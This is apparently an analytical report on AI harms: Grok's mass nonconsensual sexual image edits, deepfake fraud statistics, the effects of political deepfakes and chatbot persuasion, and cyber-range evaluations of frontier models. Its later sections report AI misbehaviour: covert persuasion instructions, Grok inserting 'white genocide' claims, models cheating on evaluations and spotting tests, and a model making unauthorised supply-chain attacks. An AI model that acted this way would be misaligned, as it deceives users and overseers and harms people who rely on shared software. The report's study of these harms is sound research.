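Early in 2026 the problem moved from specialist websites to X, one of the world's largest social networks. Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes the chatbot Grok. Users could call on Grok publicly in a conversation, and in December 2025 xAI gave it the ability to edit images. Anyone could ask it to alter a photo that somebody else had posted, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. One public message on X replaced the steps that Fontana and colleagues say an abuser previously had to take: finding a tool, obtaining a picture, making the fake in private and then distributing it somewhere else.

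Grok's image output rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Users asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual positions. Some of the women were well-known musicians, actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of a woman killed by an immigration agent in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

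The two main estimates of the total come from the newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. Fontana and her colleagues at Delft University of Technology later measured what Grok was still doing after X had restricted it.

| Count | Period | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images, sorted by AI models, with a selection checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
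| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | A random sample of 20,000 images | People of any age or sex in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image | Explicit requests for a sexual image of a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3%, or 1,526 conversations |

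The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes mainly from what each group counted. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the centre's raw count as 12,995 images out of 20,000, so there is very little sampling error. But the centre's definition is broad enough to include Musk's bikini picture, and it would also include a swimwear picture that someone requested of herself, because the centre didn't assess consent. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, and the number made without consent must be lower.

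The estimate for children is less precise. The centre found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few images in the sample, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the number of AI-made images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed as abuse in all of 2025. The two counts aren't equivalent, since a picture of a child in a bikini may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, but comparing them gives some idea of what happened when a big platform made the tool available to everybody.

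For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about eleven per person. The ratio may be different for still images, but many of them can also show the same victim, so 3 million pictures don't necessarily show 3 million different people.

X at first put the responsibility on users. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January the company limited image creation through Grok's X account to paying users, which cut the number of images significantly. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of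 real people in revealing clothing.

Conger and colleagues found that under these limits Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the limits didn't cover its separate app or website. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation had found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that users had made with the app. According to Audacy, *Wired* later found dozens of nudified images and videos on Grok's website, including some of celebrities and at least one prominent American politician.

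Governments reacted within days. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia, France, Australia, Brazil and the United States were among those that began investigations, and the European Commission opened a formal case under the EU's law on large online platforms. Some places later banned nudification. The speed of the episode is as important as the official response. One company's product decision multiplied the number of public sexual fakes in little more than a week, and the company later reduced it with another decision.

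The later Delft study shows the abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations and used an AI model to flag likely cases among those with images. One person checked all 2,643 flagged cases and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so consent was possible. Excluding them lowers the share of confirmed cases from 3.05% to 2.94%.

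The difference between 65% and 3% does not measure the effect of the restrictions. The centre counted every picture that looked sexual, whereas the Delft researchers counted only those that followed an explicit request, and they had no data from before January. They did find that about 3% of public image conversations still produced a sexual picture of a real person after the company had promised to prevent this.

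In the Delft sample, 81% of the people shown looked female, and 86% of the conversations targeted one person. Nearly a quarter of the targets appeared to be private individuals. This figure is uncertain because the AI model that sorted people into categories, such as celebrities and private individuals, was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it. The researchers treat the figure as a minimum, since the model may have put some private individuals in other categories.

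Nine of the 839 users involved accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. Suspending those nine would have been easy. Catching requests with automatic filters would have been harder, because many users asked for a series of small changes that seemed harmless individually.

Outsiders may struggle to repeat such studies. X refused the Delft team official access to its data, so the researchers collected public posts through accounts they had set up, probably in breach of the platform's rules. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, and that the problem on the platform goes well beyond Grok.

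### Effects on victims

Much of the research on victims' experiences concerns older kinds of image abuse. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 interview study of 75 people that described isolation, ruptured relationships and a lasting feeling of threat. Such interviews are good at showing what the harm is like, but they can't show how common each effect is or whether a fake hurts as much as a real photograph.

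The evidence about children has the same limitation. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* relies on a 2017 Canadian survey of people whose childhood sexual abuse had been photographed or filmed. Nearly 70% lived in constant fear that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. Most (87%) had suffered further harm, such as stalking, blackmail or sexual propositions.

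The foundation argues that the effect on a child is the same whether the image comes from a camera or from software. Part of the survey's finding should apply to fakes, because strangers can also recognise a child from a convincing fake, and classmates can share it just as easily. But the people in the survey had also been physically abused. A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude from her school photograph usually hasn't, so the 70% and 87% figures can't be assumed to apply to her.

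For some survivors, new technology adds to the harm of the original abuse. The foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have used those pictures to build image models that anyone can download for free. Another survivor told *The Guardian* that altered images could give the false impression that she had enjoyed the abuse. Neither account includes an estimate of how many survivors are affected, but both describe uses of abuse images that took great effort with earlier technology.

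Evidence on how these images affect schooling consists mostly of individual cases. Common Sense Media (2026) describes an American school where girls had to keep attending classes with the boys who had made images of them. Only one of the boys was temporarily suspended. A middle school in Louisiana expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends.

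Cases abroad have been much larger. In Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in 2023, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made the images or passed them on. In South Korea, thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated through networks on the messaging service Telegram in 2024, affecting more than 200 schools, universities and the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. These cases show that fakes can disrupt a school, but not how they affect victims' attendance, marks or later careers. There is even less evidence on work, and it comes from accounts like that of the journalist who stopped writing for months after a fake video of her spread.

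Extortion is a partial exception to the pattern of mostly female victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) says that British reports had passed the 2025 total by October, and that 95% of them involved boys. These figures cover all sexual extortion, including the many cases in which a child has sent a real picture. AI could make the crime easier by removing the need for a real picture, but Bengio and colleagues found little expert agreement on how common AI-enabled extortion is.

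Offenders may also do more harm to other children after seeing this material. The foundation cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people who used child abuse material on the dark web, in which 44% said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with children and 37% said they had done so. The respondents chose to answer an anonymous questionnaire, some may have been looking for contact anyway, and the survey was done before AI images were common. It gives good reason to doubt that synthetic images could be a safe substitute, but it doesn't measure how many extra assaults such images cause.

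The evidence shows that AI-made sexual images often do real harm, and that women and girls bear most of it. But we can't use it to calculate a total to compare with the cost of fraud or the damage from a cyberattack. That would require the number of victims, the severity of the harm to each and some way of converting distress into money or lost years of healthy life. Suppose a country had 1.1 million victims. If the average harm were valued at $1,000, the total would be $1.1 billion, and at $50,000 it would be $55 billion. Both values per victim are invented, and the research doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

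### Why the images are hard to remove

A victim can ask a website to delete a picture but can't delete an open-weight model or a LoRA add-on from someone else's computer. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts examined a dark-web forum that offered 202 such add-ons, including some for producing images of identified abuse victims and child actors. People can easily copy the files, use them offline and share them through encrypted channels.

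Offenders who care about anonymity avoid commercial services. The foundation found them warning each other not to use cloud tools such as Grok, because the company might keep records and identify them, and some forums ban users who try. Better safeguards at xAI would therefore help a woman whose colleague makes sexual images of her with whatever tool is on his phone, but would do little to stop the most committed makers of child abuse material.

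Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported through its form for non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. The company evidently had the technical ability to remove the images, but its process for abuse victims didn't work.

Closing a site or passing a law may move the activity elsewhere. A 2026 study that Fontana and colleagues cite found that new American regulation hadn't suppressed activity on three forums devoted to making sexual deepfakes. Members of such forums are probably the least likely to be deterred, and a teenager who would otherwise use an advertised app might well respond differently.

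In a July 2026 statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) described the science in this area as comparatively mature. They thought the main obstacles were getting companies to adopt common standards and building safeguards that users can't easily remove from open-weight models. For unreleased models, the most durable safeguard at present is to keep abusive material out of the training data.

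### Private harm and public life

Someone could accept all of this and still regard it as harm to individuals, with little effect on society as a whole. When comparing risks to society, they might give more weight to an attack that disrupts services everyone depends on, such as hospitals or the power grid.

Taken strictly, this objection would also exclude most fraud, which takes money from one person or company at a time. Societies usually treat burglary and domestic violence as public problems because they are common, even though each case has its own victim. By that standard, abuse that affects 2.2% of adults is already a societal harm. The objection is stronger when applied to the worst case, since no plausible sexual deepfake would do as much damage at once as a successful attack on critical infrastructure.

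A stronger reply is that the fear of abuse reaches far more people than the abuse itself, and makes women and girls less willing to take part in public life. The fear is well documented. In the American survey of 1,314 teenagers, two thirds were concerned about being shown in AI-made sexual content. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2024 British survey in which 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that someone might use AI to impersonate them or make fake images of them. A separate British study from 2026 found that 63% of children aged 8 to 12 worried about inappropriate AI-made images.

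People can worry without changing their behaviour, though. *Traces of Abuse* reports that image-based abuse can make victims distrust strangers and alter how they behave online, but this concerns existing victims and covers abuse of every kind. Incogni (2026), a privacy company, worked with the National Organization for Women to survey 10,000 American women, and discusses how online abuse limits their participation. It too deals with online abuse in general, and the survey ran from 8 to 16 January, at the height of the outcry over Grok, which may have affected the answers.

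Women in politics are frequent targets. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) describes a study that found sexually explicit deepfakes of nearly 16% of the women then in Congress. The researchers doubted that creators and distributors would respond as quickly to removal requests from women without a politician's resources.

That study shows that holding office exposes women to this abuse, but not that the abuse drives them out. It counted only people who had run for Congress, won and stayed, so it would miss a woman who decided against running because she feared a fake sex video, or a student who stopped posting photographs or speaking at public meetings. Asking potential candidates why they chose not to run, and comparing women's answers with men's, would test the claim more directly than counting fakes of members of Congress.

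## Evidence on fraud and political deception with synthetic media

Losses from fraud are easier to add up than the harm from sexual images, because they are already measured in money. But it is hard to work out what part AI played in them. A scammer may clone a voice, fake a video or have a chatbot write the messages, and the victim often can't tell.

### Official loss figures

The most detailed official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

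The FBI's AI label means only that a complaint mentions AI. It may well include complaints from people who lost their savings to a fake "AI trading robot", even if nobody used AI to deceive them, and it misses victims of romance scams who never suspected that software wrote their suitor's messages. The FBI didn't use the label in 2023 or 2024, so it has no AI figures for those years and there is no trend to examine.

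Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million. All investment scams cost over $8 billion, and the FBI interprets the gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap would be the same if most of the scammers hadn't used AI, so the $893 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

Losses in AI-related complaints averaged about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, mainly because so many of the AI-related ones involved investments. People who gave their age as 60 or over made 14% of the AI-related complaints and lost 39% of the money, an average of about $112,000 each.

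Britain's banks don't separate fraud involving AI in their main loss figures. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, puts payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4% more than the year before. The total includes fraud with stolen cards and "authorised" fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves. Losses to authorised fraud rose 19% to £576 million.

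Losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion, while British losses rose by less than 6%. Criminals had access to much the same AI tools in both countries, which is a reason not to attribute the whole American increase to AI. Cryptocurrency, reporting habits and banks' defences could all matter as much. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the American ones come from victims' complaints and the British ones from banks.

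### A video call in Hong Kong

The best-known case of deepfake fraud took place in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company. An employee received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call and saw and heard what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, before he checked with head office and learned that everyone else on the call had been fake.

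His first suspicion was correct, and it came from the request itself rather than any flaw in a picture. The deepfake worked because he trusted a face-to-face check more than his own judgement about whether the request made sense.

The case also shows how much a yearly total can depend on a few incidents. American businesses reported losing $30 million in 2025 to AI-related "business email compromise", in which a scammer poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. The Hong Kong call alone cost almost as much. Such a loss is severe for the company, but we can't infer from it how often the trick succeeds.

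### The $40 billion forecast

In 2024 Deloitte, a consulting firm that advises banks, projected that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, growth of about 32% a year. Articles about deepfakes often repeat this as a prediction that AI fraud will cost $40 billion by 2027. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a 2024 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the prediction only to "experts".

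Deloitte must have been projecting fraud in general, with AI as one cause of its growth. Its starting figure is too large to cover only fraud involving AI, since the FBI recorded $12.5 billion in losses to internet crime of every kind in 2023. As a forecast of all fraud, it has been close so far. Growth of 32% a year would have brought losses to about $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. If the forecast covered AI fraud alone, losses would have to grow about 45-fold in two years, from $893 million in 2025, to reach it.

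CSIS also cites a 700% rise in AI-enabled financial fraud in 2023, but doesn't give the starting number of cases. A rise from 10 cases to 80 would be 700%. Companies that sell fraud detection have a motive to publish figures like these. In a foreword to the British report, two such companies describe criminals using deepfakes to pass identity checks when opening bank accounts. They give percentage increases for several kinds of fraud, but don't say how much of the fraud involves AI.

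### Cloned voices and machine-written messages

Deepfakes and general-purpose AI are hardest to separate in fraud. A cloned voice is a deepfake, while a scam that uses a chatbot to keep up a false romance for months uses general-purpose AI. The FBI describes both uses within the same types of scam but doesn't divide the losses between them.

| Type of scam | AI-related losses, 2025 | All losses, 2025 | Uses of AI that the FBI describes |
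|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | Chatbots hold thousands of different conversations; fake celebrities endorse schemes on video |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | Chatbots write emails in an executive's name; cloned voices ask for payment |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | Chatbots write profiles and scripts; cloned voices imitate relatives in trouble |
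| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | Applicants disguise their voices in online interviews, mostly to get into company networks |

The only figure that comes close to isolating losses from fake voices is for "distress" calls, in which a scammer pretends to be a grandchild or other relative in an emergency. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these calls, about 0.6% of all the AI-related losses. The figure excludes losses to fake celebrities in investment advertisements, which are probably far larger, and losses by families who never learned that the voice was synthetic.

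The British figures give indirect evidence about which technology helps fraudsters more. Losses to scams in which criminals impersonate the police, a bank or another trusted organisation were the lowest since 2020. "CEO fraud", the type in which a fake video call would be most useful, cost £5.6 million in 2025, the least since 2021. Losses to investment scams reached £221.5 million and losses to romance scams £39.2 million, both record highs. The scams that grew depend on winning a stranger's trust over a long exchange of messages, which language models make easier.

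There are other explanations for these figures. Banks now check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, which stops many impersonation scams but doesn't protect a victim who believes in a fake investment. UK Finance also warns that people may take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a scam, so some of the 2025 losses come from scams that began earlier. Investment scams also use fake videos. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that machine-written conversation is a greater worry than cloned voices.

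CSIS reported in 2024 that a criminal could generate either 30 minutes of speech in a target's voice or more than 1,000 personalised phishing emails for less than $10. CSIS thought fraud had grown because AI text and audio take criminals much less work than older methods. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 specialists rated fake audio as the highest threat to finance, though not clearly above video or text.

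Fraud adds substantially to the case against AI as a whole, measured by the number of people harmed and the size of today's losses. It gives much less support for ranking deepfakes above general-purpose models, because nobody knows how to divide those losses between the two.

### The 2023 argument that deepfakes were overrated

Political deception has no measure comparable to total fraud losses, and people have disagreed for years about whether deepfakes contribute much to it. In the RAND commentary *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), the security analyst Peter Carlyon accepted that deepfakes were a problem but called them "a drop in the ocean" of disinformation.

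Carlyon argued partly from the cost of deepfakes, noting that a popular fake of the actor Tom Cruise had taken months of training, expensive chips and a skilled impersonator. He also thought people were good at recognising fakes. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed participants a convincing fake of Vladimir Putin, the participants put the chance that it was artificial at 70%, compared with 8% from the leading detection program.

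Carlyon also argued that putting a false caption on a real video is an easier way to mislead the public than making a deepfake. In the early weeks of the war between Israel and Hamas, one influential clip used old footage of North Korea's leader with invented subtitles. He added that many people share pictures without believing them. Millions viewed a crude AI image of football fans in Madrid waving a giant Palestinian flag, and he thought they did so because they liked what it stood for.

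The premise about cost no longer holds at all, because LoRA add-ons and newer editing tools have made it quick and cheap to fake a particular person. The premise about visible flaws was already failing in 2024. CSIS showed nearly 1,300 North Americans a mixture of real media and synthetic media made with publicly available tools. They classified it correctly 51.2% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Accuracy was 49% for still images, 51% for silent video, 54% for audio and 55% for video with sound. Only 10.7% recognised the most convincing synthetic image as artificial. People did worse when the speech was in a language they didn't know, and older participants had more trouble with audio than younger ones.

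That test removed most of the context that people normally have. Carlyon explained the Putin result by saying that participants had asked themselves whether Putin would really behave like that, which the program couldn't do. People can still ask that question when a picture has no flaws. But the question doesn't help much with a stranger's face, and the Arup employee asked it and then trusted the video anyway.

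Carlyon's point about easier methods has held up better. CSIS agreed a year later that selective editing and false captions still worked well, which limited the usefulness of AI for spreading false stories. Kapoor and Narayanan analysed 78 political deepfakes and argued that fears about AI election misinformation were exaggerated, since "cheap fakes" made without AI were far more common. Better tools therefore add little marginal risk from propagandists who could already deceive people at no cost, but they add much more from fraudsters who have to sound like a particular person.

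### Deepfakes in real elections

The most frequently cited case is Slovakia's 2023 election. Shortly before the vote, someone released a fake recording of leading politicians discussing how to rig it. RAND notes that the recording was quickly exposed and that the politicians concerned said it hadn't changed the result. One monitoring organisation flagged 345,000 posts containing disinformation about the election, nearly all of it conventional.

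A more serious consequence may have followed in Turkey the same year. According to CSIS, a presidential candidate withdrew after an allegedly AI-generated sex tape circulated. If the tape was real or made with ordinary editing, the case isn't evidence about AI. But it still shows how a fake could affect an election without persuading many voters, by leading a candidate to withdraw.

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. Another candidate had left the race earlier that month, which made the claim more plausible. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of first-preference votes.

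Her victory shows that the video didn't decide the election, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody can observe how the same voters would have behaved without the video. Such an effect would be hard to see. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 2% of voters see a fake and have no chance to learn the truth before voting, that half of them support its target, and that one in five of those supporters then stays home. The target loses votes equal to 0.2% of the electorate (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002), which could decide a very close race but would go unnoticed in a landslide.

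CSIS wrote in 2024 that synthetic content about politicians or other famous people had already circulated widely in most of that year's elections. Showing that such content circulated is much easier than showing that it influenced voters. A month after the American midterms of November 2026, no one seems to have published a measurement of how many voters saw deepfakes or how they responded.

### What fake videos do to beliefs

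Experiments can measure influence because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. They can test whether a fake video deceives more people than the same lie in another form.

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with a professional actor and industry partners. According to the journalism site Nieman Lab, they showed a representative sample of 5,750 people something resembling a social media feed, with real political stories and one invented scandal. Some people saw the scandal as a deepfake video and others saw or heard it in another form. The video convinced over 40% of people that the scandal had happened, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Text headlines and audio were just as convincing. The video also made people think worse of the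 politician, about as much as other fake news or a negative campaign advertisement did.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade deepfakes with text and synthetic audio on 443 people. The deepfakes planted false memories of fabricated scandals and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the targeted politician by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than plain text.

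These results give reason to worry about lies in general but are fairly reassuring about deepfakes. If a sentence of text fools as many people as a video does, the video adds little. However, the researchers chose lies that they could tell in any form, and some lies may need a picture. A written claim that Connolly had withdrawn would have been easy to check, whereas a fake report of it on a familiar news programme looks like confirmation.

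Judging a deepfake by how many people believe it can also miss part of the harm. *Beyond Credibility*, by Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, criticises earlier research for focusing on whether viewers find a video credible and neglecting its effect on their opinions. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* covers experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which fakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage. The videos had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so better ones might do more harm.

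Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, likewise found that a video could still influence people after they were warned that it was fake. This is a problem for laws that rely on labels. It also weakens Carlyon's reassurance that many people share fakes knowingly, because a viewer who isn't deceived may still think less of the person shown.

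### Real evidence dismissed as fake

A politician caught on camera can now falsely claim that the recording is a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of this lie the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found in several studies that public figures could gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal was fabricated. This worked for politicians across the political spectrum.

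It worked less well against video than against written reports. Voters evidently still treated video as stronger evidence in 2024. The protection depends on people believing that convincing video is hard to fake, and they have less reason to believe that every year.

CSIS reports that both sides in the war between Israel and Hamas dismissed real digital content as fake. It also cites research suggesting that Russia's use of synthetic media made Ukrainians much more sceptical of everything they saw online. Some of that scepticism is healthy in a country under attack, and nobody has measured how much is excessive.

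Politicians can falsely dismiss real evidence as a deepfake even when few deepfakes exist, because a fake only has to be possible. Counts of victims hardly capture this harm. For someone who thinks of societal risk as damage to shared institutions, it may be the best reason to take political deepfakes seriously. But the experiments measured a gain in support for a politician, which does not establish that courts, newspapers or elections work less well.

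### Persuasion by conversation

General-purpose models can also spread propaganda by arguing with people one at a time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest test of this, with almost 77,000 British participants. They rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking with a chatbot instructed to change their mind.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points (41%) more persuasive than a written message from the same model, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. With GPT-4.5, a later model, the advantage was 52%. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

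Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could persuade people to act, because changing a survey answer takes little effort. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

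Most of the people who signed because of the chatbot already sympathised with the cause, so the chatbots were getting supporters to act more than they were converting opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how much it changed behaviour. Most research in this field, including the deepfake experiments, has mainly measured opinions, so its results may not predict changes in behaviour.

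All these participants were paid to take part in a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot that resembled commercial products and gave registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for another eight weeks.

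One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread). The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert method would have moved about 1% of the vote, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation about 21%.

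The covert method failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Four in ten people in the group never saw the argument. But those who saw it more often weren't persuaded more, so a passing remark in a conversation about something else is evidently less persuasive than a real argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

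Voters seldom start conversations about elections with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude, and users asked for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

| Study | People | What they met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
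| Barari and colleagues | 5,750 | An invented scandal as a deepfake or in another form | Video deceived over 40%, no more than text or audio |
| *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* | 443 | Homemade deepfakes, audio or text | Voting intention down by up to 20% in some cases; video not consistently ahead of text |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Almost 77,000 | A conversation or a written message, both by AI | About 10 points against about 7 |
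| Hackenburg and colleagues | 14,779 | A conversation urging them to sign a petition | Signing up by 12.8 and 19.7 points |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 in the whole experiment | Eight weeks of covert argument | About 1 point |
| Velez and colleagues | The same experiment | One open conversation | About 21 points |

The rows measure different things. The deepfakes contained false claims about a person, while the chatbots argued for a policy or cause, and opinions about basic income are easier to change than opinions about a well-known politician. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison because it tested four chatbots against short videos about immigration, but those videos showed a real advocate rather than a deepfake.

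In the experiment by Barari and colleagues, a deepfake hurt a politician about as much as an attack advertisement. Velez and colleagues also compare their covert chatbot with campaign advertising, which research has found to have small effects. The open conversation stands out, but it needs several minutes of a willing person's attention. A video needs a few seconds and can reach people who never asked for it. If a fake changed the mind of one viewer in a hundred, a million views would change 10,000 minds. It would take about 48,000 conversations, at 21 points each, to change as many.

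A propagandist would struggle to find 48,000 willing people, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could do it easily. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This was so clumsy that many people noticed. If the eight-week experiment is a good guide, a subtler attempt would probably have little effect on each user. Outside auditors could also look for it by repeatedly sending the chatbot the same questions. Velez and colleagues accept that even a small effect could matter in a close election. They tested only one change to a chatbot's instructions, on one subject, and a company could also train the model itself to be more persuasive.

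## Tests of what general-purpose models and agents can do

Researchers could study political persuasion on willing volunteers, but they can't let a model attack real hospitals or help somebody make a real weapon. Instead, they run capability evaluations, in which they give the model a controlled task and record how far it gets. The results are mainly useful for judging the worst case and how much danger new models add to existing tools, and are of little use for estimating how many people AI is harming now.

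Tests of a model's hacking and biology abilities can give warning before harm happens. Fake nudes hardly need such tests, because the pictures already in circulation show that the tools work. Qiao and colleagues recommend testing before release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

### How a test works

To test whether an agent could break into a company's network, researchers build an imitation of one, known as a cyber range. They choose a goal with a clear result, such as taking control of the best-protected part of the network. They connect the model to scaffolding and tools, limit how much computing it may use, and let it work alone. The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so they repeat the test. They may also run an older model on the same range to help judge whether a success reflects a better model or an easy range.

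Test results depend heavily on the computing limit, which researchers usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the technology seems to be improving. A failure is therefore weaker evidence than a success, because the same model might have succeeded with a higher limit.

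Researchers also have to decide whether to test a model with the safeguards that make a public chatbot refuse harmful requests. Testing without them shows the model's underlying ability, which matters if someone bypasses the safeguards or if an equally capable open-weight model appears. But the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the product.

Models can also distort their own scores. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is. But Bengio and colleagues warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

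Other tests examine what models tend to do without permission. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Such behaviour could do harm even if no user intended it.

### A simulated company network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In AISI's tests, it finished three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

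AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network with three separate zones, protected internal traffic and software that guards individual machines. The designers did not deliberately leave a route in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research zone.

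OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but two newer models from the same company, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded each time a run finished, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that an unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

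| | Result reported in April 2026 | Result reported in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Small and weakly defended | Small, with much stronger security |
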